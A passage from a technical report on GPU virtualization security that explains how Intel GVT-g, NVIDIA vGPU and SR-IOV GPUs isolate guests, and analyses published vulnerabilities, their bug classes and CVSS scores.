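Even the IOMMU's limit on what the GPU as a whole can reach depends on the host's configuration. Linux has a mode in which the IOMMU lets the host's own devices address all of system memory, and in that mode a bad shadow entry could point to any part of it.

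### Inspecting commands before they run

Page tables limit which memory a command can reach, but some commands can also write to the GPU's control registers, use the global address space, or tell the GPU to continue reading commands from a different buffer. The GPU executes these commands without involving the CPU, so the hypervisor cannot trap them. GVT-g therefore has to find dangerous commands before the GPU starts executing them.

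The guest must write to a register to submit work, and that write traps. In the Linux version, GVT-g then does the following:

1. It copies the new commands from the guest's queue into memory that the guest cannot write.
2. It reads the copy one command at a time, looking up each command's type and length in a table. It refuses commands it does not recognize.
3. If a command accesses a register, it checks that the register is on a list of those that commands may use.
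4. If a command contains a global address, it checks that the whole range lies within the guest's slices.
5. If a command starts a privileged buffer elsewhere, it copies and inspects that buffer too.
6. It gives the approved copy to the host's i915 driver, which submits it to the hardware.

The fifth step skips most application commands because they usually sit in unprivileged buffers in a private address space, which GVT-g does not inspect by default. GVT-g relies on the GPU to ignore privileged commands in these buffers and on the shadow page tables to limit which memory the other commands can access. Inspecting everything would take much longer.

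The hardware restrictions on unprivileged buffers that GVT-g relies on had a known gap. In 2019 Intel disclosed CVE-2019-0155, a flaw that let ordinary programs change GPU page tables by writing to registers through the blitter, the engine that copies blocks of pixels. The Linux developers responded by making i915 inspect the blitter's commands on the affected chips. The disclosure concerned programs on an ordinary machine, not GVT-g guests.

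### Switching the GPU between guests

Guests take turns on the GPU's engines. Before giving an engine to another guest, GVT-g waits for the current work to finish, then saves the outgoing guest's registers and loads the incoming guest's values. The GPU saves some of this state itself, as it normally does when switching between applications, but GVT-g has to handle the rest using a list of registers. The new work comes with the root address of its own shadow page tables, and the GPU must discard any translations it has cached from the previous guest's tables.

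If a register is missing from the list, one guest's value could remain in it during another guest's turn. A stale translation would be worse because it could let the next guest's work access the previous guest's memory. A guest can also submit work that never finishes, and inspecting individual commands cannot reliably detect this in advance. The other guests then wait until i915 detects the hang and resets the engine.

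### The kinds of bug to expect

The first place to look for weaknesses is GVT-g's lists, which must cover every command that can affect another guest and every register that such a command could change. Intel adds commands and registers with each GPU generation, and an omission can let a dangerous one through. Refusing anything unknown is safer, but a missing entry then blocks legitimate work. Zhenyu Wang (2019) submitted a kernel fix for one such case, in which the command parser had refused access to a register that guests were entitled to use.

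A guest with several virtual CPUs can also use one to change a command while another submits it. If GVT-g checked the command in the guest's memory and the GPU then read it from the same place, the guest could replace it between the check and the read. Copying the command first prevents this, but only if the host never rereads a length or an address from the original after checking it.

GVT-g also has to keep its own records consistent with the guest's actions. It creates and frees shadow tables, pins and releases guest pages, and keeps copies of commands until the GPU has finished with them. If it frees or releases any of these too early, the GPU or the host may keep using memory that has since been reassigned. Errors are especially hard to handle because they can interrupt an operation when only some of its objects exist.

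Finally, many requests contain an address and a size, and the host has to check both. Checking only the two ends of a global range is not always enough, because a guest has one slice in the aperture and another in the hidden part. A range could begin in the first slice and end in the second, covering other guests' memory in between. Zhang's patch *drm/i915/gvt*, titled with the path to GVT-g's kernel code, tightened the check by requiring both ends to lie in the same slice.

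### CVE-2022-3707, a double free

CVE-2022-3707 came from an error in tracking shadow tables. In *drm/i915/gvt*, Zheng Wang (2022) traced the sequence of function calls that led to the flaw.

GPU page tables can map memory in units of 4 KiB or 2 MiB. If a guest uses a 2 MiB entry but the host cannot map the memory behind it as one block, GVT-g splits the entry into 512 small ones. It allocates a new shadow table for them and prepares each 4 KiB page for DMA. In the flawed version, a failure partway through had these consequences:

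1. The function doing the split freed the parent shadow table, the one that was to contain the 2 MiB entry.
2. It returned an error to its caller.
3. The caller, which did not know that the parent table had gone, freed it again as part of its own error handling.

The second free acts on memory that the kernel may have already reallocated. With Wang's fix, the splitting function cancels only the DMA mappings it made and frees only the new table, leaving the parent to the caller. The fix entered Linux in version 6.2-rc3, according to the record in openEuler's copy of the patch.

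Support for 2 MiB pages, a performance feature, introduced the bug. Ordinary use would seldom expose it, since a DMA mapping has to fail at the right moment. In *CVE-2022-3707*, Red Hat attributes that failure to an overload of the graphics card's system resources and warns that a local user could crash the system. Red Hat scored the bug 5.1 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) scored it 5.5. A double free in a kernel can sometimes lead to code execution, but Red Hat's description mentions only the crash. It also does not establish that a guest could cause the failure at will, although guests do choose the page-table entries that lead to this code.

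### An unchecked size and two cleanup errors

CVE-2019-11085 was more serious. To give a guest direct access to its aperture slice, QEMU asks GVT-g to map the slice into QEMU's address space. GVT-g started the mapping at the right place but did not check its length, so a request longer than the slice would also map aperture memory belonging to others. Zhenyu Wang's fix restricts mappings to the virtual GPU's own range. The error came in with VFIO support in Linux 4.10 and had been in released kernels for almost two years when the fix arrived in January 2019.

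Red Hat's *CVE-2019-11085* warns that an attacker might corrupt memory to reach other virtual machines' resources, crash the host or gain privileges. In its bug report, Red Hat says that a KVM guest could crash the host. However, the code that the patch fixes handled mapping requests from QEMU, which a guest cannot make itself, so a guest would presumably have had to gain control of QEMU first or induce it to send a bad request. Red Hat and NVD disagreed on whether the damage could spread beyond the vulnerable component. Red Hat judged that it could and scored the flaw 8.8, while NVD scored it 7.8. Hosts were vulnerable only if an administrator had set them up to share Intel graphics with guests, which was not the default.

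Two later entries concern cleanup in debugfs, a file system that kernel developers use for debugging. BellSoft's *CVE-2023-54098* (2025) describes a flaw in which GVT-g uses a pointer to a directory that the kernel has already removed, after someone on the host detaches the GPU from its driver. Cybersecurity Help's *SB2025100888* (2025) covers CVE-2023-53625, a null pointer error in related code that lets a local user crash the system. Both are lifetime errors, and neither entry describes a way for a guest to trigger them.

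Three of the four GVT-g flaws involve lifetimes, and one involves an unchecked size. In none of them did a guest get a forbidden command past the scanner or change a command after inspection. That may mean copying works well, but four flaws are too few to show it. Researchers also had less reason to look for flaws in GVT-g, which needs particular Intel chips and special configuration, than in a feature that runs on most servers.

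### Replacement by SR-IOV and loss of support

Intel now describes SR-IOV as the replacement for GVT-g. Its compatibility table lists SR-IOV for 12th, 13th and 14th generation Core processors and for the Flex series of data centre GPUs. According to Intel's SR-IOV toolkit page, 12th generation chips can present up to seven virtual functions.

Intel's documents conflict on which processors were the last to support GVT-g. The table lists it for 10th generation chips and for Rocket Lake, one of the two 11th generation families, but shows no graphics virtualization for Tiger Lake, the other. An Intel support article lists the graphics in 6th to 9th generation processors as the last with GVT-g, and lists Tiger Lake as supporting SR-IOV. Anyone planning to use a 10th or 11th generation chip would need to test it.

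Owners of older chips cannot move to SR-IOV without buying new hardware, and GVT-g, which they depend on, has few maintainers. Intel archived its GVT-g repository on 3 October 2024. In a January 2025 email exchange, Zhenyu Wang wrote that before leaving Intel he had asked how the company would maintain the code and had received no real answer. Zhi Wang (2025), the other maintainer, replied in *GVT-g status* that he worked on it mostly as a hobby, on a desktop with a Skylake processor.

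In April 2025, *drm/i915/gvt* (Nikula, 2025) changed the status of GVT-g from "Supported" to "Odd Fixes", the kernel's label for code that receives only occasional patches. The Linux kernel's *List of maintainers* still includes GVT-g under that status, with both Wangs as reviewers and no maintainer. Existing hosts can continue to use GVT-g because its code remains in the kernel. But they depend on that code to keep their guests apart, and no one now has the job of fixing new flaws in it.

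## NVIDIA vGPU: recurring vulnerabilities in the Virtual GPU Manager

GVT-g has few maintainers left, but NVIDIA still sells and updates vGPU, its own mediated virtual GPU, which lets several guests share one data centre card. Its host component, the Virtual GPU Manager, takes requests from every guest, and NVIDIA has repeatedly fixed flaws in it that a hostile guest could exploit. The highest-rated flaw since January 2025 scored 9.9 out of 10 and appeared in a bulletin of 30 September 2026.

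Outsiders cannot study the manager as closely as they can study GVT-g, because NVIDIA publishes only part of the source code. Much of the public information about the manager's design comes from NVIDIA's user guide and patches NVIDIA has posted for the Linux kernel. NVIDIA's security bulletins usually describe each flaw in two sentences.

### The parts of a vGPU host

On a Linux host running KVM, a guest's request can involve four pieces of NVIDIA software.

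| Part | Where it runs | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Guest driver | In the guest | Submits the guest's GPU work and asks the host for anything it cannot set up alone |
| Manager process | On the host, one for each virtual GPU | Answers one guest's requests |
| Host kernel driver | In the host's kernel | Controls the physical card and divides its memory and queues |
| GSP firmware | On the GPU System Processor, a small processor inside the GPU | Sets up the hardware for the drivers |

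NVIDIA calls the whole host package the Virtual GPU Manager, including both the kernel driver and the process. When a bulletin places a flaw "in the Virtual GPU Manager", it could be in either. An attacker who takes over the kernel driver controls the host, but one who takes over a confined process still has to get past the host's kernel.

Giving each virtual GPU its own process keeps other guests' data in other processes, but an attacker can still go on to attack the host's kernel driver. The same is true of giving each guest its own virglrenderer process.

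### How a guest's request reaches the manager

A vGPU guest's driver needs the host's help to set up its queues and page tables. In outline, a request works like this:

1. The guest's driver writes the type of request and its parameters into memory that it shares with the host.
2. It notifies the host, and the manager process reads the request.
3. The manager checks that the guest may have what it is asking for and that any object the request refers to belongs to that guest.
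4. The manager asks the host's kernel driver to carry out the request, and the driver may pass part of the work to the firmware.
5. The manager writes the result back to the shared memory.

Once its queue exists, the guest submits work directly to the GPU, so the manager sees far fewer operations than GVT-g does.

The operations it does handle are more complicated than GVT-g's, which mostly involve single register values and commands of known length. A request to NVIDIA's manager can include a block of data and its length, or refer to an object that an earlier request created. An attacker with administrator rights in the guest can choose all of these values and send requests in an order that NVIDIA's driver would never use.

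### Why a virtual function does not remove the manager

On NVIDIA's older cards, host software had to keep the guests' system memory apart, as in GVT-g. Since the Ampere generation (2020), NVIDIA has supported vGPU on SR-IOV, which gives each virtual GPU its own IOMMU table. The IOMMU therefore prevents guest A's virtual function from reading guest B's system memory, even if the manager mishandles A's addresses.

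However, the virtual function is not usable until host software has prepared it. NVIDIA engineer Zhi Wang (2024), in *Introduce NVIDIA GPU Virtualization (vGPU) Support*, proposed an open-source manager for Linux in a series of 29 patches. The patch titles show what the host has to do to create one virtual GPU:

1. Upload the definition of the chosen vGPU type to the firmware.
2. Reserve GPU memory for the guest.
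3. Reserve channels, the numbered queues through which the guest will submit work.
4. Reserve and map another block of memory, the management heap.
5. Register a client with the firmware for the new virtual GPU.
6. Boot the virtual GPU.
7. Open a channel for remote procedure calls (RPCs), which are requests that one program sends for another to carry out.

The host would not need most of these steps if it only had to hand out virtual functions. It also has duties that last as long as the guest runs. Under the kernel documentation proposed in *vfio/nvidia-vgpu* (Wang, 2025), the host's core driver must forward events from the card, including changes to the SR-IOV configuration. The same document lists live migration among the features of NVIDIA's VFIO driver. In a live migration, one host saves the state of a running virtual GPU and another loads it. A guest can influence much of that state,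 so the code that loads it must check its input as carefully as the code that reads requests.

As on any SR-IOV card, the IOMMU does not control access to GPU memory, so guests depend on the host to reserve it correctly. Wang specifies that each guest keeps exclusive use of its share until the host destroys the virtual GPU. If the host gave two guests overlapping ranges, or reassigned a range without clearing it, the IOMMU would not detect the error.

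The host's driver also keeps a pool of channel numbers for virtual GPUs and must track which channels belong to them so that it can report faults to the right place. A tracking error could connect one guest's queue or fault report to another guest.

### More work in the firmware

NVIDIA has moved part of the driver's work from the CPU to the GSP firmware, and vGPU depends on that firmware in the Linux patches. According to Wang, the core driver can report vGPU support only if the card offers SR-IOV, the driver's list includes that model, the loaded firmware supports vGPU, and initialization succeeds. The 2024 patches also reserve more memory for the firmware when vGPU is on.

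Wang explains in the patch series *gpu* that the firmware needs the addresses of the virtual functions' register ranges to identify which events belong to them. Since the host also has the firmware boot each virtual GPU and then opens an RPC channel to it, some of the manager's work for each guest presumably runs on the card.

This moves code that handles guest input off the host's CPU, which makes a direct takeover of the host less likely. But all the guests on a card share the same firmware. An attacker who controlled it could probably interfere with every guest's GPU memory, and none of that access would pass through the IOMMU. NVIDIA signs the firmware so that a guest cannot simply replace it, but a signature does not prevent flaws in genuine firmware. The September 2026 bulletin listed firmware flaws in NVIDIA's display driver package, according to Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性*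 (2026).

### An open-source manager

NVIDIA's 2024 patches supported a single guest and listed one tested card, the L40. They built on nouveau, an older open-source driver for NVIDIA cards. NVIDIA later switched to Nova, a new kernel driver written in Rust, which prevents many memory errors. In its 2025 KVM Forum talk, *Upstreaming NVIDIA vGPU Support*, NVIDIA again proposed making each virtual GPU a virtual function under VFIO.

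Progress has been slow. In July 2026, Wang (2026), in *gpu*, posted the fifth version of the patches that start the firmware with vGPU enabled, describing them as part of the first milestone. The kernel's *History log of /linux/drivers/gpu/nova-core/vgpu.rs* now lists that change. Open Source For You's *NVIDIA Adds vGPU Support to Open-Source Nova Driver* reports that NVIDIA has since posted 13 patches that add a manager and a VFIO driver to Nova. Nova is not yet ready for general use.

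An open manager would let outsiders check which requests a guest can send and how the host validates them. It would also put the manager's host code in the kernel, as with GVT-g, so a guest that exploited it would gain kernel access without first having to escape from a process. Whether the change improves security depends on how much guest input the new kernel code handles and how much goes straight to the firmware.

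### Manager flaws since January 2025

The table lists named flaws that NVIDIA or vulnerability databases have linked to the manager. NVIDIA numbers its software by both driver branch and vGPU release. Branch R535 belongs to vGPU 16, R580 to vGPU 19 and R595 to vGPU 20. "Code execution" in the table also covers data theft, tampering and denial of service.

| Date | CVE number | Bug class | Stated impact | Score | Affected releases |
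|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | CVE-2024-0146 | Buffer copy without a size check | Code execution | 7.8 | R530, R535 |
| July 2025 | CVE-2025-23283 | Stack buffer overflow | Code execution | 7.8 | Linux-style hypervisors, before the July update |
| July 2025 | CVE-2025-23284 | Stack buffer overflow | Code execution | 7.8 | R570 |
| July 2025 | CVE-2025-23285 | Wrong permissions on global resources | Denial of service | 5.5 | R535, R570 |
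| July 2025 | CVE-2025-23290 | Exposure of card-wide metrics | Information disclosure | 2.5 | R535, R570 |
| October 2025 | CVE-2025-23352 | Uninitialized pointer access | Code execution | High | Before vGPU 16.12, 18.5 and 19.2 |
| January 2026 | CVE-2025-33220 | Heap use-after-free | Code execution | High | Before the January update |
| May 2026 | CVE-2026-24192 | Numeric conversion error leading to a heap overflow | Code execution | All impacts high (CVSS 4.0) | Before the May update |
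| May 2026 | CVE-2026-24200 | Use-after-free of stack memory | Code execution | 7.0 | Up to vGPU 16.13, 19.4 and 20.0 |
| May 2026 | CVE-2026-24201 | Out-of-bounds write | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service | 5.8 | Up to vGPU 16.13, 19.4 and 20.0 |
| September 2026 | CVE-2026-47574 | Not given in press reports | Not given in press reports | 9.9 | Linux manager |

The September bulletin is by far the largest. It covers 114 vulnerabilities, 98 in the display driver and 16 in vGPU software, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Kritikus Nvidia-frissítés érkezett régebbi GPU-khoz* (2026). Of these, one was critical, 76 were high severity and 37 were medium. Security NEXT counts 63 high and 35 medium among the display driver's flaws, which leaves one critical, 13 high and two medium in the vGPU software.

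It also appears to be the latest bulletin to cover vGPU. NVIDIA published another on 24 November, but it covers software for the company's Jetson and IGX embedded computers, according to Security NEXT's *NVIDIA、「Jetson Linux」「IGX OS」の複数脆弱性に対処* (2026).

### The same few mistakes

Nine of the eleven flaws in the table have a known bug class and are clearly linked to the manager's own code. The other two, CVE-2026-47574 and CVE-2026-24192, may be in shared driver code. Of the nine, four are writes past the end of a buffer, two are uses of memory after its release, and one is the use of an uninitialized pointer. The remaining two let a guest reach something that belongs to the whole card. The known flaws in GVT-g, which shares no code with NVIDIA vGPU, also come from unchecked sizes and lifetime errors.

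NVIDIA has not published the faulty code, but the bug classes have typical causes.

A **stack buffer overflow** can happen when a function reserves a fixed amount of space for a request's data but copies as many bytes as the request specifies. The stack also holds the address where the program should resume when the function ends. A guest that overwrites this address may be able to make the host run code of its choosing. Compilers can insert a check that detects many such overwrites, in which case the attacker can only cause a crash unless they find another way in.

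A **numeric conversion error** can bypass a size check that looks correct. Suppose a guest gives a length of 4,294,967,312 bytes, which is 2^32 + 16. If one part of the program stores this length in 32 bits, the value becomes 16, and the program allocates a 16-byte buffer. Another part that still uses the full length then writes far past the end of the buffer.

In a **use-after-free**, one request typically frees an object while another still holds its address, and the memory may have been reused by the time the second request accesses it. In the stack version, as in CVE-2026-24200, a function passes on the address of one of its local variables and then returns. Other code later uses that address, which by then points into another function's data.

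An **uninitialized pointer** is a pointer that the program uses before assigning it an address. A guest could cause this by sending requests in the wrong order or by making an operation fail halfway. The program then treats whatever was left in that memory as the address, so an attacker who can influence those contents may be able to control the address.

Rust prevents most of these errors in ordinary code, which is an argument for using it to write the new Nova-based manager. It would not have prevented CVE-2025-23285 or CVE-2025-23290, which came from mistakes about what a guest should be able to access.

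### Guest-to-host flaws

NVIDIA states that "a malicious guest" could cause the error in four of the flaws: CVE-2024-0146, recorded in GCVE's *CVE-2024-0146* (2025); the two stack overflows of July 2025; and the uninitialized pointer in NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025) for October. The January 2026 use-after-free appears to belong with them. Each could in principle begin a guest-to-host escape.

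The two stack overflows probably affect different sets of hosts. NVIDIA limits CVE-2025-23283 to "Linux-style hypervisors", according to Tenable's *NVIDIA Virtual GPU Manager Multiple Vulnerabilities (July 2025)* (2025), but describes CVE-2025-23284 without that limit. GCVE's *CVE-2025-23284* (2025) lists only branch R570, so hosts on older branches may be unaffected by that flaw.

The wording changed in May 2026, when MITRE's *CVE-2026-24200* (2026) and GCVE's *CVE-2026-24201* (2026) referred to "an attacker" without mentioning a guest. An attack would still most likely come from a guest, because the manager's main job is serving guests. But the new wording could also describe an attacker with an account on the host, which would be a much smaller problem for a cloud provider.

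Administrators cannot always rely on the lists of affected releases. MITRE's entry for CVE-2026-24200 pairs the Linux platforms for vGPU 20 with versions up to 19.4, and those for vGPU 19 with versions up to 16.13. GCVE's entry for CVE-2026-24201, a vulnerability from the same bulletin, pairs every release with its own version numbers, so the rows in MITRE's entry are probably shifted by one. Anyone who took MITRE's entry literally could conclude that a vulnerable vGPU 20 host was safe.

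### Cross-VM flaws

CVE-2025-23290 is the clearest cross-VM flaw in the table. According to GCVE's *CVE-2025-23290* (2025), a guest could obtain metrics for the whole GPU, which might be influenced by work in other virtual machines. The guest did not have to corrupt memory, because the manager failed to limit the metrics to the guest's own virtual GPU.

NVIDIA did not specify the metrics. If they included the card's overall utilisation or memory use, a guest could subtract its own share and learn when a neighbour was working and perhaps how heavily. That would not reveal the neighbour's data, so a low score is reasonable. On a card with only two guests, though, the guest would know that the remaining activity came from the other one.

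CVE-2025-23285 may also let one guest affect other guests. NVIDIA reports that the manager let a guest access "global resources", which could cause denial of service. GCVE's *CVE-2025-23285* (2025) classifies this as a wrong permission on a critical resource. If these resources serve the whole card, as the word "global" suggests, one guest could stop the others from using them.

Another flaw, CVE-2026-24197, involves Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), NVIDIA's feature for dividing a GPU into partitions with their own memory and processing units. According to Tenable's *NVIDIA Virtual GPU Manager Multiple Vulnerabilities (May 2026)* (2026), it could corrupt data or cause a hang while someone reconfigures the partitions. Operators can give MIG partitions to guests, but a guest cannot normally reconfigure them, so the flaw may depend on something the host's administrator does.

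### Flaws in the guest driver and shared code

A flaw that exists only in the guest driver mainly threatens the guest's owner. However, NVIDIA's guest and host drivers share a lot of code, so the same flaw can exist in both.

GCVE's *CVE-2026-24187* lists both the guest driver and the Virtual GPU Manager as affected by a use-after-free. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24191* lists guest drivers, and the manager on Windows Server and Azure Local, as affected by a flaw in the Windows display driver. A cloud tenant could not use such a flaw against the host if only local users there can reach the faulty function, but the flaw might allow an escape if a guest's request can also reach it.

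The same question applies to CVE-2026-24192. Cybersecurity Help's *Incorrect Conversion between Numeric Types in NVIDIA vGPU software (Virtual GPU Manager)* (2026) names the manager in its title, but its description places the error in NVIDIA's Linux display driver and attributes the attack to "a local user".

Automated scanners blur the distinction further. Tenable's list for July 2025 includes a race condition in NVIDIA's installer, which is unrelated to requests from guests. Its list for January 2026, mistakenly titled *NVIDIA Virtual GPU Manager Multiple Vulnerabilities (January 2025)*, includes a flaw in Project G-Assist, an assistant for PC gamers that no vGPU host needs. Counting every CVE in such a list would greatly overstate how often the manager itself fails.

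The distinction also determines who must install the update. A tenant can update the guest driver, which protects the guest's own accounts. Only the host's operator can update the manager, and a hostile tenant will keep whichever guest driver is most useful for an attack.

### How scope changes a score

Most of the scores above use version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). One of its inputs, scope, records whether a flaw in one component can harm something under a different security authority. NVIDIA scored CVE-2026-24200 with scope "unchanged", even though a guest-to-host escape seems an obvious case of such harm.

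The other inputs for that flaw are a local attack (0.55), high complexity (0.44), low privileges (0.62, or 0.68 if the scope changes), no action by another user (0.85), and high impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability (0.56 each). The three impacts combine into one number:

1 − (1 − 0.56)³ = 0.915

| Step | Scope unchanged | Scope changed |
|---|---|---|
| Impact | 6.42 × 0.915 = 5.87 | 7.52 × (0.915 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.915 − 0.02)¹⁵ = 6.05 |
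| Exploitability | 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.44 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 1.05 | 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.44 × 0.68 × 0.85 = 1.15 |
| Total | 5.87 + 1.05 = 6.92 | 1.08 × (6.05 + 1.15) = 7.77 |
| Score, rounded up | **7.0** | **7.8** |

NVIDIA's choice of "unchanged" scope is defensible because the vulnerable manager already runs on the host under the host's authority. If the damage is confined to the host, the attack crosses no further boundary after exploiting the flaw. The argument for "changed" is that the host also holds other guests' data, and each guest is supposed to be a separate security domain. Red Hat and NVD disagreed in the same way over the unchecked size in GVT-g.

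NVIDIA's own scores are harder to reconcile. It scored CVE-2025-23284, a stack overflow that a malicious guest could cause, at 7.8 with scope unchanged. Tenable gives CVE-2026-24187, the use-after-free in shared driver code, a score of 8.8 with scope changed and all other inputs identical. An operator who patches in order of score would therefore fix the flaw with the explicit route from a guest second.

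Even CVE-2025-23290, which leaks other guests' metrics, has its CVSS scope marked as unchanged. Marking it as changed would raise the score from 2.5 to 2.8.

### What the 9.9 implies

The two press reports give the 9.9 score for CVE-2026-47574 but not the inputs behind it. If NVIDIA used CVSS 3.1, as it did for the manager's earlier scores, it must have rated the flaw as a network attack with scope changed. In that version, a flaw with scope unchanged can score at most 9.8. With scope changed, the maximum is 9.3 for a local attack and 9.6 for one from an adjacent network.

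The most familiar combination that gives a score of 9.9 is a low-complexity network attack that requires only low privileges and no action by another user, and has a high impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability. Other combinations also give 9.9, so this one is only a likely guess.

The network rating is odd for a component that takes its input from guests on the same machine. NVIDIA may have found a way to reach the flaw over a real network, or it may have reasoned that cloud tenants control their guests remotely. The second explanation could also justify higher scores for the earlier flaws. CVE-2025-23284, for example, would also score 9.9 with a network vector and changed scope. The gap between 7.8 and 9.9 therefore doesn't establish that the September flaw is technically worse than its predecessors. It is still the one to patch first, since NVIDIA has seen the code and chose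 the higher rating.

### What short bulletins cannot show

A phrase such as "a malicious guest could cause a stack buffer overflow" leaves out how a guest reaches the faulty code. Triggering the overflow might require administrator rights in the guest, or an ordinary program might be able to do it through the driver. The faulty code might run on every host, or only during live migration, with MIG, or on cards without virtual functions. An operator who knew these conditions could sometimes turn off a feature until the next maintenance window. Without that information, the only safe response is to update every host.

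The bulletins also contain little information about how hard a flaw is to exploit. "Might lead to code execution" can describe anything from a reliable escape to a theoretical possibility. The attack complexity rating gives some indication. NVIDIA rated it low for CVE-2025-23284 and high for CVE-2026-24200, presumably because exploiting the latter depends on timing or on conditions that the attacker cannot fully control. But the rating can only be low or high, and outsiders cannot check it without the code.

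Nobody outside NVIDIA has publicly checked its account of most of these flaws. The NVD entries that GCVE reproduces for the 2024 and 2025 flaws are marked "Deferred", and their scores come only from NVIDIA. The entries also list how the flaws were discovered as "unknown", so it is unclear whether NVIDIA's staff, outside researchers or customers found them.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation of any of these flaws when it assessed them. For CVE-2025-23284, GCVE also shows an automated forecast of about a 0.2% chance of exploitation. Both are only mildly reassuring, because an attacker who escaped from a guest would be inside a cloud provider's network, where outsiders see little, and the provider might not report the attack.

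The number of flaws listed in NVIDIA's bulletins has risen sharply. The October 2025 bulletin had six entries in one public copy, and the May 2026 bulletin fixed 14 flaws, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack*. The September bulletin listed 114. The code is unlikely to have become eight times worse in four months, since much of it must have existed in May. More searching, better tools or a decision to publish more of NVIDIA's internal findings would each better explain the increase. But the bulletins do not record when the flaws were introduced, so they do not rule out a recent change that introduced many at once.

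A higher vulnerability count could be good news if it means NVIDIA is finding old flaws before attackers do. It would be more useful to know how long each flaw had existed and whether the same kinds keep appearing in new code.

### Public research on the manager

No researcher appears to have published a working escape through the Virtual GPU Manager. Cybersecurity Help lists no public exploit for CVE-2026-24192, and Tenable's *NVIDIA Virtual GPU Manager 多個弱點 (2025 年 1 月)* (2026) lists none for the January 2026 flaws.

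That is weaker evidence of safety than it would be for widely available software. To test the manager, a researcher needs a supported card, a licence and a host they can risk crashing, and must analyse closed-source programs. By contrast, Bania could test shader compilers on an ordinary PC. A well-funded attacker can afford the same equipment as a cloud provider and has no reason to publish the results.

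Research on NVIDIA's other ways of sharing a GPU does not fill the gap. Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026), in *PAGE404*, found that tenants on separate MIG partitions of a GH200, which combines an Arm processor with a GPU, could leak information to each other. They tested containers that shared one host driver, not virtual machines, and they note that vGPU does not support Arm platforms.

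One of their two leaks depends on delays in the shared driver, so it may not work between guests that each run their own driver. The other comes from counters in the hardware that all the partitions share. A similar leak between guests is conceivable on any card whose virtual functions share such hardware, and neither the manager nor the IOMMU could stop it.

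## AMD and Intel GPUs with SR-IOV virtual functions

AMD and Intel leave more of the virtualization work to the GPU than NVIDIA does, whose virtual functions depend on a large host program called the Virtual GPU Manager. On AMD and Intel GPUs, a physical function (PF) driver on the host creates the virtual functions (VFs) and allocates resources to them. Each guest then runs a GPU driver on its own VF, and very little of what that driver does is visible to the host.

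AMD sells its SR-IOV GPU virtualization as MxGPU. AMD's *Getting started with Virtualization* lists five supported Instinct accelerators, from the MI210X to the MI355X, and one supported graphics card, the Radeon PRO V710. The Linux driver for the physical function (PF) is the GPU-IOV Module (GIM), which AMD released as open source in April 2025. Slashdot's *AMD Publishes Open-Source GIM Driver For GPU Virtualization, Radeon 'In The Roadmap'* noted that AMD had not announced a plan to add GIM to the mainline Linux kernel, so operators must get its security fixes from AMD.

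Intel's PF driver, Xe, is in the mainline kernel. It works with the GuC, a microcontroller inside Intel's GPUs that schedules work and passes messages between drivers. The source code of GIM and Xe is public, but the firmware and hardware designs they depend on are closed.

### What the GPU does in place of the host

GVT-g had to trap, translate or inspect anything a guest did that could affect others. An SR-IOV GPU handles most of this itself.

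| Task | GVT-g | SR-IOV GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Keep guests' system memory apart | Host software maintains shadow page tables | The IOMMU uses a separate table for each VF |
| Divide graphics memory | Host software checks every global address | The GPU enforces limits that the PF driver has set |
| Protect control registers | Each access traps to the host | The GPU offers each VF a reduced set of registers |
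| Stop dangerous commands | Host software scans privileged commands | The GPU restricts what a VF's commands can reach |
| Switch between guests | Host software saves and loads registers | The GPU and its firmware save and load state, under a schedule the host can adjust |

*Securing Self-Virtualizing Ethernet Devices* (Smolyar, Ben-Yehuda and Tsafrir, 2015) describes the same division in network cards. The PF can configure the device and move data, while a VF can only move data. To change the configuration, a guest's driver typically has to send a request to the PF driver, which checks it first.

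With SR-IOV, the host never sees the guest's commands. This puts a lot of privileged host code out of the guest's reach, but it also means the host can't stop a bad command. A kernel developer could fix a mistake in GVT-g's list of permitted registers with a short patch. In an SR-IOV GPU, the equivalent list is in silicon or signed firmware, so only the vendor can change it, if anyone can.

### Creating virtual functions and numbering them

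The host creates VFs by writing the number it wants into the PF's SR-IOV registers. The same group of registers contains two fixed numbers, First VF Offset and VF Stride, which determine every VF's requester ID:

ID of VF n = ID of the PF + First VF Offset + (n − 1) × VF Stride

For this sum, the requester ID is a single 16-bit number, with eight bits for the bus, five for the device and three for the function. A PF at 41:00.0 has the ID 4100 in hexadecimal. If the offset is 4 and the stride is 1, the third VF has the ID 4100 + 4 + 2 = 4106, which is 41:00.6. The fifth has the ID 4108. The function field only goes up to 7, so the sum carries into the device field and that VF appears at 41:01.0, as if it were on another device.

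The hypervisor uses this formula to match each VF to its IOMMU table. It then relies on the GPU to put the right ID on every request, and neither the hypervisor nor the IOMMU can check that it does.

Suppose guest A has the first VF, 41:00.4, and guest B has the third, 41:00.6. Guest A requests a copy from address 0x1000. If the GPU's copy engine mistakenly sends the read under guest B's ID, the request looks normal, so the IOMMU translates the address with guest B's table and the read returns guest B's page. If the engine uses the PF's ID, 41:00.0, the IOMMU applies the host's table, which on some hosts covers all of system memory.

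A GPU has many engines that can make memory requests, including those for graphics, copying, video and JPEG images. Each engine must track which guest a job belongs to, from submission until the job's last memory request leaves the card. The IOMMU relies on this tracking to separate guests, so an error in any one engine can break the isolation between them.

### Dividing memory and time

Before a guest can use a VF, the PF driver has to assign GPU memory to that VF. On Intel cards with their own memory, an administrator can set a quota for each VF or let Xe divide the memory automatically. Xe then fills in the Local Memory Translation Table (LMTT), which the GPU uses to translate a VF's memory addresses into physical addresses in the card's memory, as the IOMMU does for system memory.

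NVD's *CVE-2025-38511 Detail* describes a mistake in this step. Xe wrote entries for the memory assigned to a VF but did not clear the rest of the pages it had allocated for the table. If a page had room for 512 entries and the VF needed 300, the other 212 would keep their old contents, which could include valid-looking entries for other VFs' memory or the PF's.

A guest that used an address beyond its share might then have reached someone else's data. The guest could not have chosen what the leftover entries pointed to, so an attack would have required luck or a way to influence earlier allocations. The kernel developers described the flaw as a risk and did not report an attack. The fix clears every new page of the table.

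Guests also have to share the GPU's time. For Intel GPUs that take turns between functions, recent kernels have three settings for each VF:

- The execution quantum is how long the VF may run before another gets a turn.
- The preemption timeout is how long the GPU waits for the VF's work to stop when its turn is over.
- The priority determines, among other things, whether an idle VF keeps its turn.

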